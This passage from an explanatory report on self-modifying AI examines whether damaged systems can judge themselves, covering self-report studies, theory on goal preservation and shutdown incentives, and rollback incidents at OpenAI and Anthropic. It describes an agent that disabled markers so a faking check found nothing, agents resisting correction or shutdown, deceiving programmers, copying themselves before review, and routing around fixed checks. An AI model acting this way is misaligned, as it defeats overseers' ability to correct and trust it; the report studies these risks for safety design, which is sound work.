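Even so, the self-checks found some faults that an earlier test had missed. That test ran 28 versions of the program on a million inputs and compared only their final answers, while the self-checks could detect a wrong value in the middle of a calculation. A self-modifying system has similar access to its own intermediate steps, so its checks can add to an outside test even if they aren't reliable enough to replace it.

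### What language models report about themselves

In a language model, the same weights usually produce both the model's behaviour and its answers about that behaviour, so a change in the weights could alter both. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether models can detect such a change. It uses *emergent misalignment*, a side effect in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in many unrelated ways.

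Researchers trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the damage by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models answered each of 320 provocative prompts ten times, and the original GPT-4.1 graded the answers for harmfulness. At each stage they also described themselves as harmless or harmful in four ways, including a numerical rating and a choice between two languages, one standing for each description. The models saw no examples of their own behaviour.

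The table shows the averages, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Training data | Measure | After harmful training | After corrective training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 39% |
| Trivia | Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 | 77% |
| Code | Measured harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 | 38% |
| Code | Self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 | 36% |

The harmful models gave themselves significantly higher harmfulness ratings than the original models gave themselves. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models with this kind of damage could evidently still report a good deal about it.

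The trivia models' self-ratings fell much further than their measured harmfulness, so the self-ratings overstated their recovery. The gap came mainly from the smaller models. The largest trivia model's measured harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The averages in the table imply that the two smaller models fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, although their self-ratings dropped as well. An operator who stopped the repair when these models rated themselves harmless would have stopped too early.

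Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of each model's ten answers to a prompt, while the self-rating was an average. If corrective training cut a model's share of harmful answers from 50% to 10%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten would fall only from 99.9% to 65%. A self-rating that accurately reflected the 80% fall in harmful answers would then seem to overstate the improvement. The published averages aren't enough to determine how much of the trivia models' gap arose this way. For safety, though, the worst answer in ten may be the one that matters, and a self-rating based on typical behaviour would not reflect it.

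Vaugrante and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have learned during training to describe themselves as harmful, without examining their internal states. Such a self-description could still warn of harmful behaviour, as long as it changes when the behaviour does. Vaugrante and colleagues don't consider self-reports sufficient for oversight, because a model capable of deception might misreport its own state.

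Earlier studies that Vaugrante and colleagues cite had similar results. Models trained to make risky decisions or write insecure code could describe these habits, although the training data never stated them. Models could also learn to predict their own future answers. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model could notice changes to its internal activity, which is closer to recognising damage. Lindsey added the pattern for a particular concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it rarely reported an injection when there was none. If a monitor performed this way, its alarms would be credible, but it would miss most changes of this kind.

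### Errors that a model is making now

Knowing that one tends to make mistakes is different from noticing a particular mistake. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether language models notice a reasoning error as they make it. Four models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved maths problems in steps. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, read the solutions without these percentages and located the first error in each. Theron checked 30 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 28.

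The models' average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Their confidence in the whole solution fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of first errors for Meta's Llama, and at fewer than 2% for the other three models. Theron also measured the chance that a model gave a wrong step a lower confidence rating than a sound step at the same position in a solution. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.500 to 0.561.

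The models could often act on doubt that came from outside. Theron stopped solutions just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's confidence ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let it continue. The low ratings gave no hint of what was wrong, but they led to more correct final answers in all four models. One model reached the right answer 38.5% of the time when it was also instructed to re-examine earlier steps whenever the rating was below 50%.

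Doubt also did damage when the reasoning was sound. Theron therefore calculated how often a monitor's warnings must be right for them to help on balance. If a warning raises the success rate by G after a wrong step and lowers it by H after a sound one, the share of correct warnings has to exceed:

H / (G + H)

The table gives the results without the extra instruction:

| Model | Gain after a wrong step, G | Loss after a sound step, H | Share of warnings that must be right |
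|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 points | 13.0 points | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 points | 7.6 points | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 points | 18.1 points | 45% |

The models' own confidence would not meet this standard. Llama's confidence fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of first errors and 4.1% of comparable sound steps. If one step in five were wrong, warnings triggered by such falls would be right about 35% of the time, well short of the 56% required for Llama. They would also miss more than nine in ten errors.

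These were small models, and stronger ones may do better. Theron also tested only the confidence that models stated. Probes of a model's internal activity, like those De Negri and colleagues used to predict endless repetition, might find errors that the stated confidence misses. A damaged system may contain evidence of its errors that it doesn't report, much like the stroke patients who deny their paralysis but act in ways that take it into account.

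The two studies are compatible. Vaugrante and colleagues asked about a general tendency that training had spread across much of the model's behaviour. Theron asked about single steps, and a model that has just written a step has already treated it as correct. Asking a self-modifying agent about its general behaviour might therefore reveal that a change has made it more harmful, even if the agent would not notice a particular harmful act while carrying it out.

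### Which damage leaves self-assessment intact

An agent is most likely to still assess itself accurately when the damage lies outside the part that does the assessing. If an edit to an agent's harness breaks a tool, the language model is unchanged and can read the error messages as well as before. The same was true of the agent in *Hyperagents* that noted that its accuracy on paper review had fallen, because its instructions had changed but its model and recorded scores had not. If the edit had also stopped scores from being recorded, the model would have been just as capable but would have had nothing to judge.

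Harmful text in an agent's instructions or memory is a harder case, because the model reads that text while it judges its own work. A simple remedy is to have a fresh copy of the same model, started without the text, assess the agent's recent work. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused nearly all requests for harmful code before it stored its lessons on programming, so a copy without those lessons would probably have recognised many of the harmful requests that the changed agent accepted.

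Changing a model's weights leaves no clean copy unless someone has saved the old ones. If they have, the earlier version can judge the later one. Vaugrante and colleagues did much the same when they had the original GPT-4.1 grade the harmfulness of its altered versions' answers. A judge chosen this way doesn't have the new damage, but it still has any weakness it had before. For example, an old version that can't recognise a certain security hole will approve a new version that creates one.

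Whether a damaged system still gives normal-looking answers matters more than how severe the damage is. The 9-billion-parameter model that reduced its own accuracy to zero could not have usefully judged anything afterwards, but any outside test would have exposed the failure at once. A moderate decline is more dangerous because the system's answers remain fluent and confident, and its report that nothing is wrong looks the same as it did before the damage.

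Designers can test how reliable a system's all-clear is by planting known faults and counting how many the system reports. Suppose 5% of changes are harmful and the system wrongly reports harm after 10% of the harmless ones. If it detects 90% of the harmful changes, a change it clears has a 0.6% chance of being harmful. If a modification lowers its detection rate to 60%, that chance rises to 2.3%. At a detection rate of 10%, the chance is 5%, the same as without the check. Designers need to plant new faults each time, since a system could learn to report old ones without getting better at finding others.

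This test covers errors that the system would still count as errors. If a change alters what the system counts as harm, the system might describe its new behaviour accurately and report that nothing is wrong.

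## Whether a system with changed goals would choose to go back

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent may fully understand and report that it used to protect books, that it now burns them, and that its designers object. But if it chooses actions by predicting how many books will burn, it will rate a return to its old goals as a bad choice.

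If the agent had only become worse at finding books, it would still have a reason to accept a repair, because the repair would help it protect more of them. A change of goals removes that reason, because the agent then judges the change by its new goals.

### Why an agent would keep its new goals

Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. The argument concerns agents that predict the results of their actions and choose the action with the highest expected utility. If u is the agent's present utility function, the agent will restore its earlier goals only if:

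expected u after going back ≥ expected u after staying the same

An agent usually achieves more of its goals if its future versions pursue the same goals. This gives it a reason to protect its original goals before a harmful change, but to protect the new ones once the change has happened.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that even if an agent learned that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it would still rate switching to that goal poorly, because it judges every option by the goal it has. It would also have a reason to deceive the programmers, for instance by pursuing the intended goal until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

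Omohundro lists three exceptions:

- A utility function can refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function has the value zero.
- An agent that is short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.
- An agent might start to value retaliation for its own sake and reveal this to others, to deter them from attacking it.

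In the third case, the agent may have no reason to change back once the threat has passed.

The argument applies less clearly to today's language-model agents, which don't necessarily plan around their own future versions. The misaligned models that rated themselves as harmful did not hide the change, though an agent protecting its new goals might have. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent that edits its own prompt or trains its own weights may end up pursuing a proxy for its original goal. It might then decline to go back simply because its current instructions describe the proxy as success.

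### Three ways to value the future

Whether an agent would make a harmful change in the first place depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present goals but assumes that changing itself won't affect how it chooses actions later. A *realistic* agent also uses its present goals, but it predicts how changing itself would alter its later choices.

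Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose the agent now earns 0.5 per step on average, and would earn 0.01 if it stopped caring about chess. Suppose also that it has a *discount factor* of 0.99, which means that it values each step 1% less than the one before. The highest total it can reach is then 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The three agents would value the two options as follows:

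| Agent | Value of keeping the chess goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 50 | 1 | Keeps the chess goal |

After the switch, the hedonistic agent would score a return to chess at 50 and its present state at 100, so it would have a reason to stop anyone restoring the old goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about surviving, though it might also not mind being shut down. The ignorant agent is more likely to harm itself by accident. A Mars rover of this kind might hit a rock and damage its computer because it planned its route as if nothing outside it could affect its decision-making.

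Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of a realistic agent will act as well as the first version would have, judged by the first version's goals. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new version would act worse in some situation that might arise, keeping the present version has a higher expected value. The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value, so it won't install the new version. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent judging by its present utility function won't change that function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer proof also covers ties.

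The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows what each change to itself would do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Omohundro expects agents to avoid this kind of cheating if their utility functions refer to events in the world, such as games actually won, rather than to a number in memory. Yampolskiy disagrees in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and considers the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

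Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses. If the designers chose the wrong goal, or a fault or an attacker changed it, a realistic agent will preserve that goal just as carefully. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will resist its designers' corrections. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals over time might rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges any later goals by its present ones and finds them worse.

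### Small errors that compound

Real agents don't always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices can fall short of the best total future utility by a small amount, ε. They prove that a self-modifying agent of this kind can lose up to the following amount of future utility by step t, where γ is the discount factor:

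smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

This happens because discounting makes distant losses look small. An agent at step 1 multiplies a loss at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, so it can accept a change that will do great damage later and still be within ε of the best choice at step 1. The table shows the result for a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, which is a thousandth of the highest possible total.

| Steps after the start | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
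|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 15 |
| 688 or more | 100 |

An agent that made equally small errors but couldn't modify itself would never lose more than 0.1. More impatient agents can deteriorate faster. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same error of a thousandth of the maximum, the loss can be total after 66 steps.

Errors in an agent's knowledge don't grow in this way. If an agent always finds the best action but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. The agent keeps its slightly wrong goal, so the goal gets neither worse nor better. The same holds if the agent is slightly wrong about how the world works.

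Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case and don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. They also assumed that the agent could make any change at any time and that nobody outside could correct it. They see their result as a reason for more research on correction. An agent that reviews its own changes may still decline, because its review is subject to the same errors.

### A defeated check without a change of goals

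The Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects agents by test scores, hid a fault even though nobody had changed its goals. Its language model sometimes wrote a fake record of running a program's tests and showed them passing. According to Sakana AI, the agent later read these records and mistakenly concluded that its code had passed.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the system 150 rounds to stop the model from faking records. They scored each agent from 0 to 2, with higher scores for fewer detected fakes. The software normally attached markers to real records, and the model tended to copy them into its fakes, so the check searched the model's text for the markers. One agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the faking, partly by removing fake records from its output. Another scored 2 after only two modifications because it had stopped the software from adding the markers, against explicit instructions.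 The check therefore found nothing, even though the model still faked records.

People discovered this because the archive recorded every edit. The score alone would have misled them, because a program that always restored the highest-scoring version would have kept the agent that had hidden the fault and discarded the one that had partly fixed it.

Neither the language model's weights nor the researchers' aim changed. The failure required only a difference between the score and that aim, and a way to raise the score without achieving it. The researchers had even hidden the checking code from the agents, because the agents cheated this way more often when they could see the code.

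### A judge outside the system

One reply to the argument about changed goals is that the system doesn't have to decide, because people or a separate program that still uses the original standard can judge the change and restore the old version. This worked for the Darwin Gödel Machine because the judges had an accurate record, could understand the edit and had full control over the agents. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make a system's internal logic too complex for people to understand.

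A more capable system is harder to keep under control. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Soares and colleagues don't think penalties for deception would solve this, because the agent would still have a reason to search for forms of deception that the penalties don't cover.

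They would prefer a system with no reason to resist, which they call *corrigible*. It must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them;
4. preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues show how difficult this is with a simple shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working, and there is a 30% chance that people will press the button. It can prevent a press with a utility penalty of 1, or cause one with no penalty. The table shows the agent's expected utility at different rewards for shutting down.

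| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 16 | 11.8 | 9 | 16 |

The agent prevents the press if the reward is too low and causes one if it is too high, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm people. With these numbers, the agent gains nothing by interfering if the reward is between about 6.7 and 10. The easier it is to prevent a press, the closer the reward has to be to 10, and the safe range shifts whenever the agent's prospects change.

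Soares and colleagues therefore examine a variation on Armstrong's method that keeps adjusting the reward so that, whatever the agent does, its expected utility is the same whether or not people press the button. But this removes any reason for the agent to keep the button working. Suppose a rewrite would make the agent slightly faster but delete the code that shuts it down. The adjusted reward makes up for anything the agent would lose in a shutdown, so the agent accepts the rewrite. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent wouldn't give up even the smallest amount of utility to preserve its shutdown behaviour, so it fails the fourth requirement.

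The adjusted agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it values heads on a fair coin toss at 10 and tails at 0, so it values just watching the toss at 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, so it values this plan at 10.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block updates to its goals at no cost, and it short-sightedly pursues that predicted reward. Because the prediction already includes the benefit of blocking updates, the agent gains nothing by blocking them. Hudson reports that the new goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, and that they led to corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given them through prompts. Installing such a goal before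 anything goes wrong could prevent the problem, but it gives less protection against a fault or accidental edit that replaces the corrigible goal itself.

### Going back unless someone confirms the change

Designers could also make reversion the default. A new version would run for a fixed period, such as a day, and then a program outside the system would restore the old version unless an outside party had confirmed the new one. The changed system would not have to agree to go back, and nobody would have to notice the harm. A change that the outside party overlooked completely would be undone, whereas it would stay if reversion depended on someone raising an alarm.

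Fallenstein and Soares use a similar default for actions that lack a valid proof, and MOSS's supervisor uses one for new versions that fail its health checks. But an agent with harmful goals would pass those health checks as long as it ran smoothly.

Reversion by default works only if the system cannot tamper with the timer, the saved version or the means of confirmation. The reviewers must also judge each version by the original standard, because comparing it only with the previous version could hide a slow decline.

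Reviewing takes time, too. If an agent makes 100 changes a day and each review takes 15 minutes, each day's changes take 25 hours to review. Reviewers could approve changes in batches, but then one bad change would mean losing the good ones in its batch.

An agent with changed goals would also have a reason to behave well until the review was over, so that the change would be confirmed. It could instead act before the deadline, for example by copying itself to other machines, and restoring the original machine would not remove the copies. Omohundro expects even a chess-playing robot to try to copy itself this way if its designers are careless.

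Going back may also not solve the problem, because the restored version is the one that made the change. With the same goals, information and opportunity, it may well do so again. The designers therefore have to block that change or fix what led to it, which they can do only if the record of what happened survives the rollback.

### A part that the system cannot rewrite

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring a built-in part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, and that the system can't modify. Their reason is that a system that can rewrite its principles may have no incentive to keep them.

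Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that every self-modification needs something of this kind, because the part making a change has to stay the same while it makes it. Perrier represents an update as an operation U and the system's way of telling states apart as an operation D. The two *commute* if their order makes no difference:

UD − DU = 0

If the update alters D, the order generally matters. Perrier proves that any self-description the system builds from D will then usually change too, unless the differences cancel out. The theorem concerns an abstract algebra, so it can't show how a particular agent would behave. But it makes precise why a system that can rewrite all its own tests can't rely on them to show that it is still the same system.

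Perrier also cites earlier research on how to build a real Gödel machine, which found that either each evaluator needs another to check it, without end, or the designers must declare one fixed. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine did the latter by fixing its benchmarks. In some other systems, the fixed part is smaller. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit even the procedure for making modifications.

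Omohundro doubts that barriers to self-modification would hold, because an intelligent system will treat them as problems to solve. If it can't change its own code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation. It might also run an interpreter (a program that carries out instructions written as data) on top of the fixed code and change only those instructions. The protected files would be intact, but the system would behave differently.

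The agent that defeated its check did so by removing the markers the check looked for, without altering the check itself. So a fixed part also needs inputs that the system can't falsify, and enough control over the system's actions to stop them. Designers can arrange this for a narrow limit such as a spending cap, but it is much harder for a judgement about goals, which has to draw on evidence from almost everything the agent does.

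A fixed part may also contain mistakes, which are permanent if nobody can rewrite it. For example, an evaluator with the wrong standard could keep halting good versions and approving bad ones. Designers can keep the ability to correct it, but a system with changed goals would then have a reason to steal their access or deceive them into making the change it wants.

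## How AI systems are rolled back in practice

When AI companies release a new model, they rely on people and monitoring programs outside the model to judge whether it should stay, and they keep the old version ready in case they need to restore it. In the company cases below, people made the changes rather than the AI systems themselves, but a self-modifying system would need the same saved versions, measurements and a way to switch back.

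### Releasing a version in stages

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Engineers save each version under its own number, with everything needed to run it, including weights, instructions, code and settings.
2. They test the new version on stored tasks.
3. In a *shadow run*, the new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers. The Simplex architecture introduces a new controller in the same way.
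4. The new version answers a small share of real requests, such as 1%. Engineers call this a *canary release*.
5. A program compares the two versions on measures such as errors, speed and user ratings.
6. If a measure gets worse by more than a set amount, the program sends all requests back to the old version. Otherwise the new version's share grows in stages to 100%.

Engineers learn less from a shadow run of an agent than from one of a chatbot, because the agent can't send real emails and so never has to deal with the replies.

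Staged release also can't reveal a fault that nothing triggers during the release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on an outage of its cloud services. Google had added a feature on 29 May 2025 and released it region by region. The faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release, so the fault stayed hidden in every region until the code was needed.

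### What a 1% release can detect

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to a new version. The old version handles 90% of requests well, and the new one handles 89% well. The engineers want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of a miss. The other 99% of requests give them an almost exact figure for the old version, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new one. The number of scored requests they need is about:

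n = 1.645² × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is 0.90, p₁ is 0.89, and 1.645 is how many standard deviations above the mean a normally distributed value must be to fall in the top 5%. The result is about 10,000 requests, or one day of traffic for the 1% release. The program raises the alarm if the new version handled fewer than about 89.5% of them well.

That assumes every answer gets a score. If the scores come from users and they rate only one answer in 100, the same test takes 100 days.

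| Drop from 90% | Scored requests needed | Time if every answer is scored | Time if 1 in 100 is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 470 | 1 hour | 5 days |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 1 day | 100 days |
| 0.5 points | 40,000 | 4 days | 13 months |
| 0.1 points | 980,000 | 14 weeks | 27 years |

The table treats requests as independent. Requests from the same user tend to go well or badly together, so a real release would need more requests than the table lists.

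Releasing to more users shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of requests needed. If every answer were scored, a full release would collect 10,000 in about 15 minutes. With a small or full release, the 1-point drop causes about 100 extra bad answers before the alarm. The small release limits the harm after the alarm. If people take another day to respond, it causes about 100 more bad answers, while a full release causes 10,000 more.

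### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
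| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor early use and feedback, and by Sunday they are sure that something is wrong |
| Late on Sunday | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a quick rollback came after a very large number of conversations.

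OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had generally done well on stored tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. OpenAI's written principles for the model discourage sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it.

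The calculation for the 1% release holds only if the score falls when quality falls, but many users preferred the flattering answers. A larger trial would therefore only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. A larger sample had the same effect in the simulated operations service, where it led a gate to approve the removal of safeguards.

Expert testers noticed the flattery first, and then the public did. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that widespread complaints came before the rollback. A system that judged itself by user ratings would have kept the change. A copy of the earlier GPT-4o might have caught the problem if asked to compare old and new answers for flattery, since ordinary users could recognise it by reading. But OpenAI's release process did not yet include a check for flattery, so someone would have had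 to think of looking for it.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August 2025, although nobody had changed their weights. The faults were in the software and settings used to run the models on three kinds of chip. The date comes from Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

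| Fault | Began | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong kind of server | 5 August | 4 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted some output | Late August | 2 September |
| A compiler mistranslated code that helps choose the next token | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Users complained from early August, but Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and began investigating in late August. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the fault much more common. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

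Suppose sending a request to the wrong server made a good answer 20 percentage points less likely. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, average quality would fall by 0.16 points, and by the earlier formula, detecting the drop would take about 380,000 scored requests. If 16% were misrouted, average quality would fall by 3.2 points, and about 1,100 scored requests would be enough. Individual users could have noticed the problem much sooner than it could be detected in the average. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later requests tended to go there too, so the same people repeatedly got bad answers.

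Finding the causes was harder than detecting that something was wrong. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints didn't point to a single cause. By 9 September, Anthropic had announced fixes for two faults and was still investigating reports about another model. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, it announced that it had identified the causes of all the reported problems.

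Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it find the bugs. The models could do little to help, because a model receives a request without any record of which server should have handled it. A simple program could probably have found the routing fault by comparing the type of each request with the type of server that received it. Like a parity equation, this check wouldn't require judging the quality of an answer. Reading the source code would not have revealed the compiler fault, which makes it a milder, accidental version of the problem Thompson described.

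### Three more changes in 2026

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returns to an idle session | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
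| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Monitoring worked for the first change. Anthropic's tests had shown that the agent would do slightly worse with less reasoning, and the company judged that the extra speed was worth it. Users disagreed, so Anthropic made the reasoning setting easier to find. Most people still kept the default, and the company eventually restored the old default.

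The second change contained a bug. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead it did so on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week.

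The third change limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in final answers for most tasks. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and they removed the limit immediately.

Users again provided the decisive evidence, partly through a feedback command in the program. The agent would have had trouble diagnosing the problem on its own, because the bug removed the record it needed to compare its actions with its earlier reasons.

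A different model could have caught the bug before release. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code, along with the related code it needed for context, and the model found the bug. Opus 4.6, one of the models the bug affected, did not. This was a single test on code the engineers already knew was faulty, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version the public uses. It also promised to release changes that might make the agent less capable gradually, with *soak periods* in which a change has to run for a time before the release continues.

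### MOSS

MOSS, which rewrites the code of the personal agent OpenClaw, applies a similar procedure to an agent that has only one user. Cai and colleagues decided against a canary release because each agent runs as a single copy, tied to its user's conversations, memories and passwords. MOSS instead relies on trials before it switches to the new code and rollback afterward.

MOSS collects bad conversations from periodic scans and users' complaints, and works on them in batches of up to eight pieces by default. Before any repair, the coding agent scores the old conversations on four to seven criteria per task, such as whether the agent reported its results properly. These criteria stay fixed, so later rounds can't be scored on easier ones. The throwaway copies of the new version then attempt each failed task several times, and the coding agent scores them on the same criteria. MOSS can accept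 the new version, try again, or conclude that the language model or the agent's design makes a repair impossible.

Once the user approves an accepted version, the supervisor stops the agent's *container*, the sealed environment in which its software runs, and starts a container with the new version. The user's data is stored outside the container, so it carries over.

The supervisor has to be outside the container for safety, and also because a program that has stopped can't start its own replacement. The supervisor keeps a separate record of the last good version, so an outdated request to switch versions can't trap the system in a loop of rollbacks.

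In the test on four audit tasks, the repair added 177 lines of code and changed or created three files. The software gave the user's approval automatically, so the test shows that the switch works but not whether people can judge such a patch.

Replaying failed tasks may make a repair look better than it is. Suppose an agent handles a task well half the time. The replayed batch contains only attempts that went badly, so even an unchanged agent would appear to fix half of them on a second attempt. MOSS compares its trials with the original conversations and doesn't rerun the old version first. Doing so would show how much of the improvement came from chance. The published increase in scores on the audit tasks avoids this problem because a separate grader averaged three attempts per task before and after the repair.

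User consent can also fail. Users can read the plan, the code and the scores, but they normally approve the new version by telling the agent, which then runs the command that installs it. An agent with a harmful change could describe the patch misleadingly, or perhaps run the command without asking. A confirmation outside the agent, such as a button in a separate program, would be safer.

### What a health probe cannot see

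MOSS's four health checks test whether the agent has sent a heartbeat signal in the last 30 seconds, whether its container is running, and whether two status commands succeed. They quickly detect a version that crashes or fails to start, but a version that starts normally can pass the three required rounds of checks in about 15 seconds.

All seven changes at OpenAI and Anthropic would have passed such a probe, because the service kept answering in each case. The probe would also miss a fault that takes an hour to develop, such as the one that affected idle Claude Code sessions, or a fault in a chat service that the user opens once a month.

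MOSS can find these faults only by scanning conversations or through a complaint from the user, and a user who enjoys flattery might never complain about it. A single user also supplies little evidence. At 50 requests a day, with every answer scored, a drop from 90% to 89% would take about 200 days to detect, and a drop to 85% would take more than nine days. Pooling results from many users' agents would speed up detection, but only if the agents ran the same code, and agents that each rewrite themselves gradually lose that advantage.

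### When changes come faster than alarms

The number of newer changes on top of a bad one is roughly the time taken to detect the bad change divided by the time between changes. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. When the sycophantic update failed, staff recognised the problem within days, the update was the obvious likely cause, and they had a recent version to restore. In 2026, Anthropic made the second change to Claude Code 22 days after the first, while complaints about the first were still coming in, and both changes were active for 12 days.

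If an agent changed itself every day and took 30 days to detect a harmful change, it would have made about 30 newer changes by then. It could return to the version from a month before and lose all of them, or remove only the bad change and risk breaking whatever depended on it. Anthropic was able to fix the routing fault and the idle-session bug without reverting everything to an old version because engineers had found the exact causes.

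Slower releases solve part of this problem because the effects of each change have time to appear before the next one. The same reasoning applies to generations of models when one model helps build the next. A fault in a model could get into the training code or data of its successor, and restoring the older model would not remove it from there.

### Waiting periods between generations

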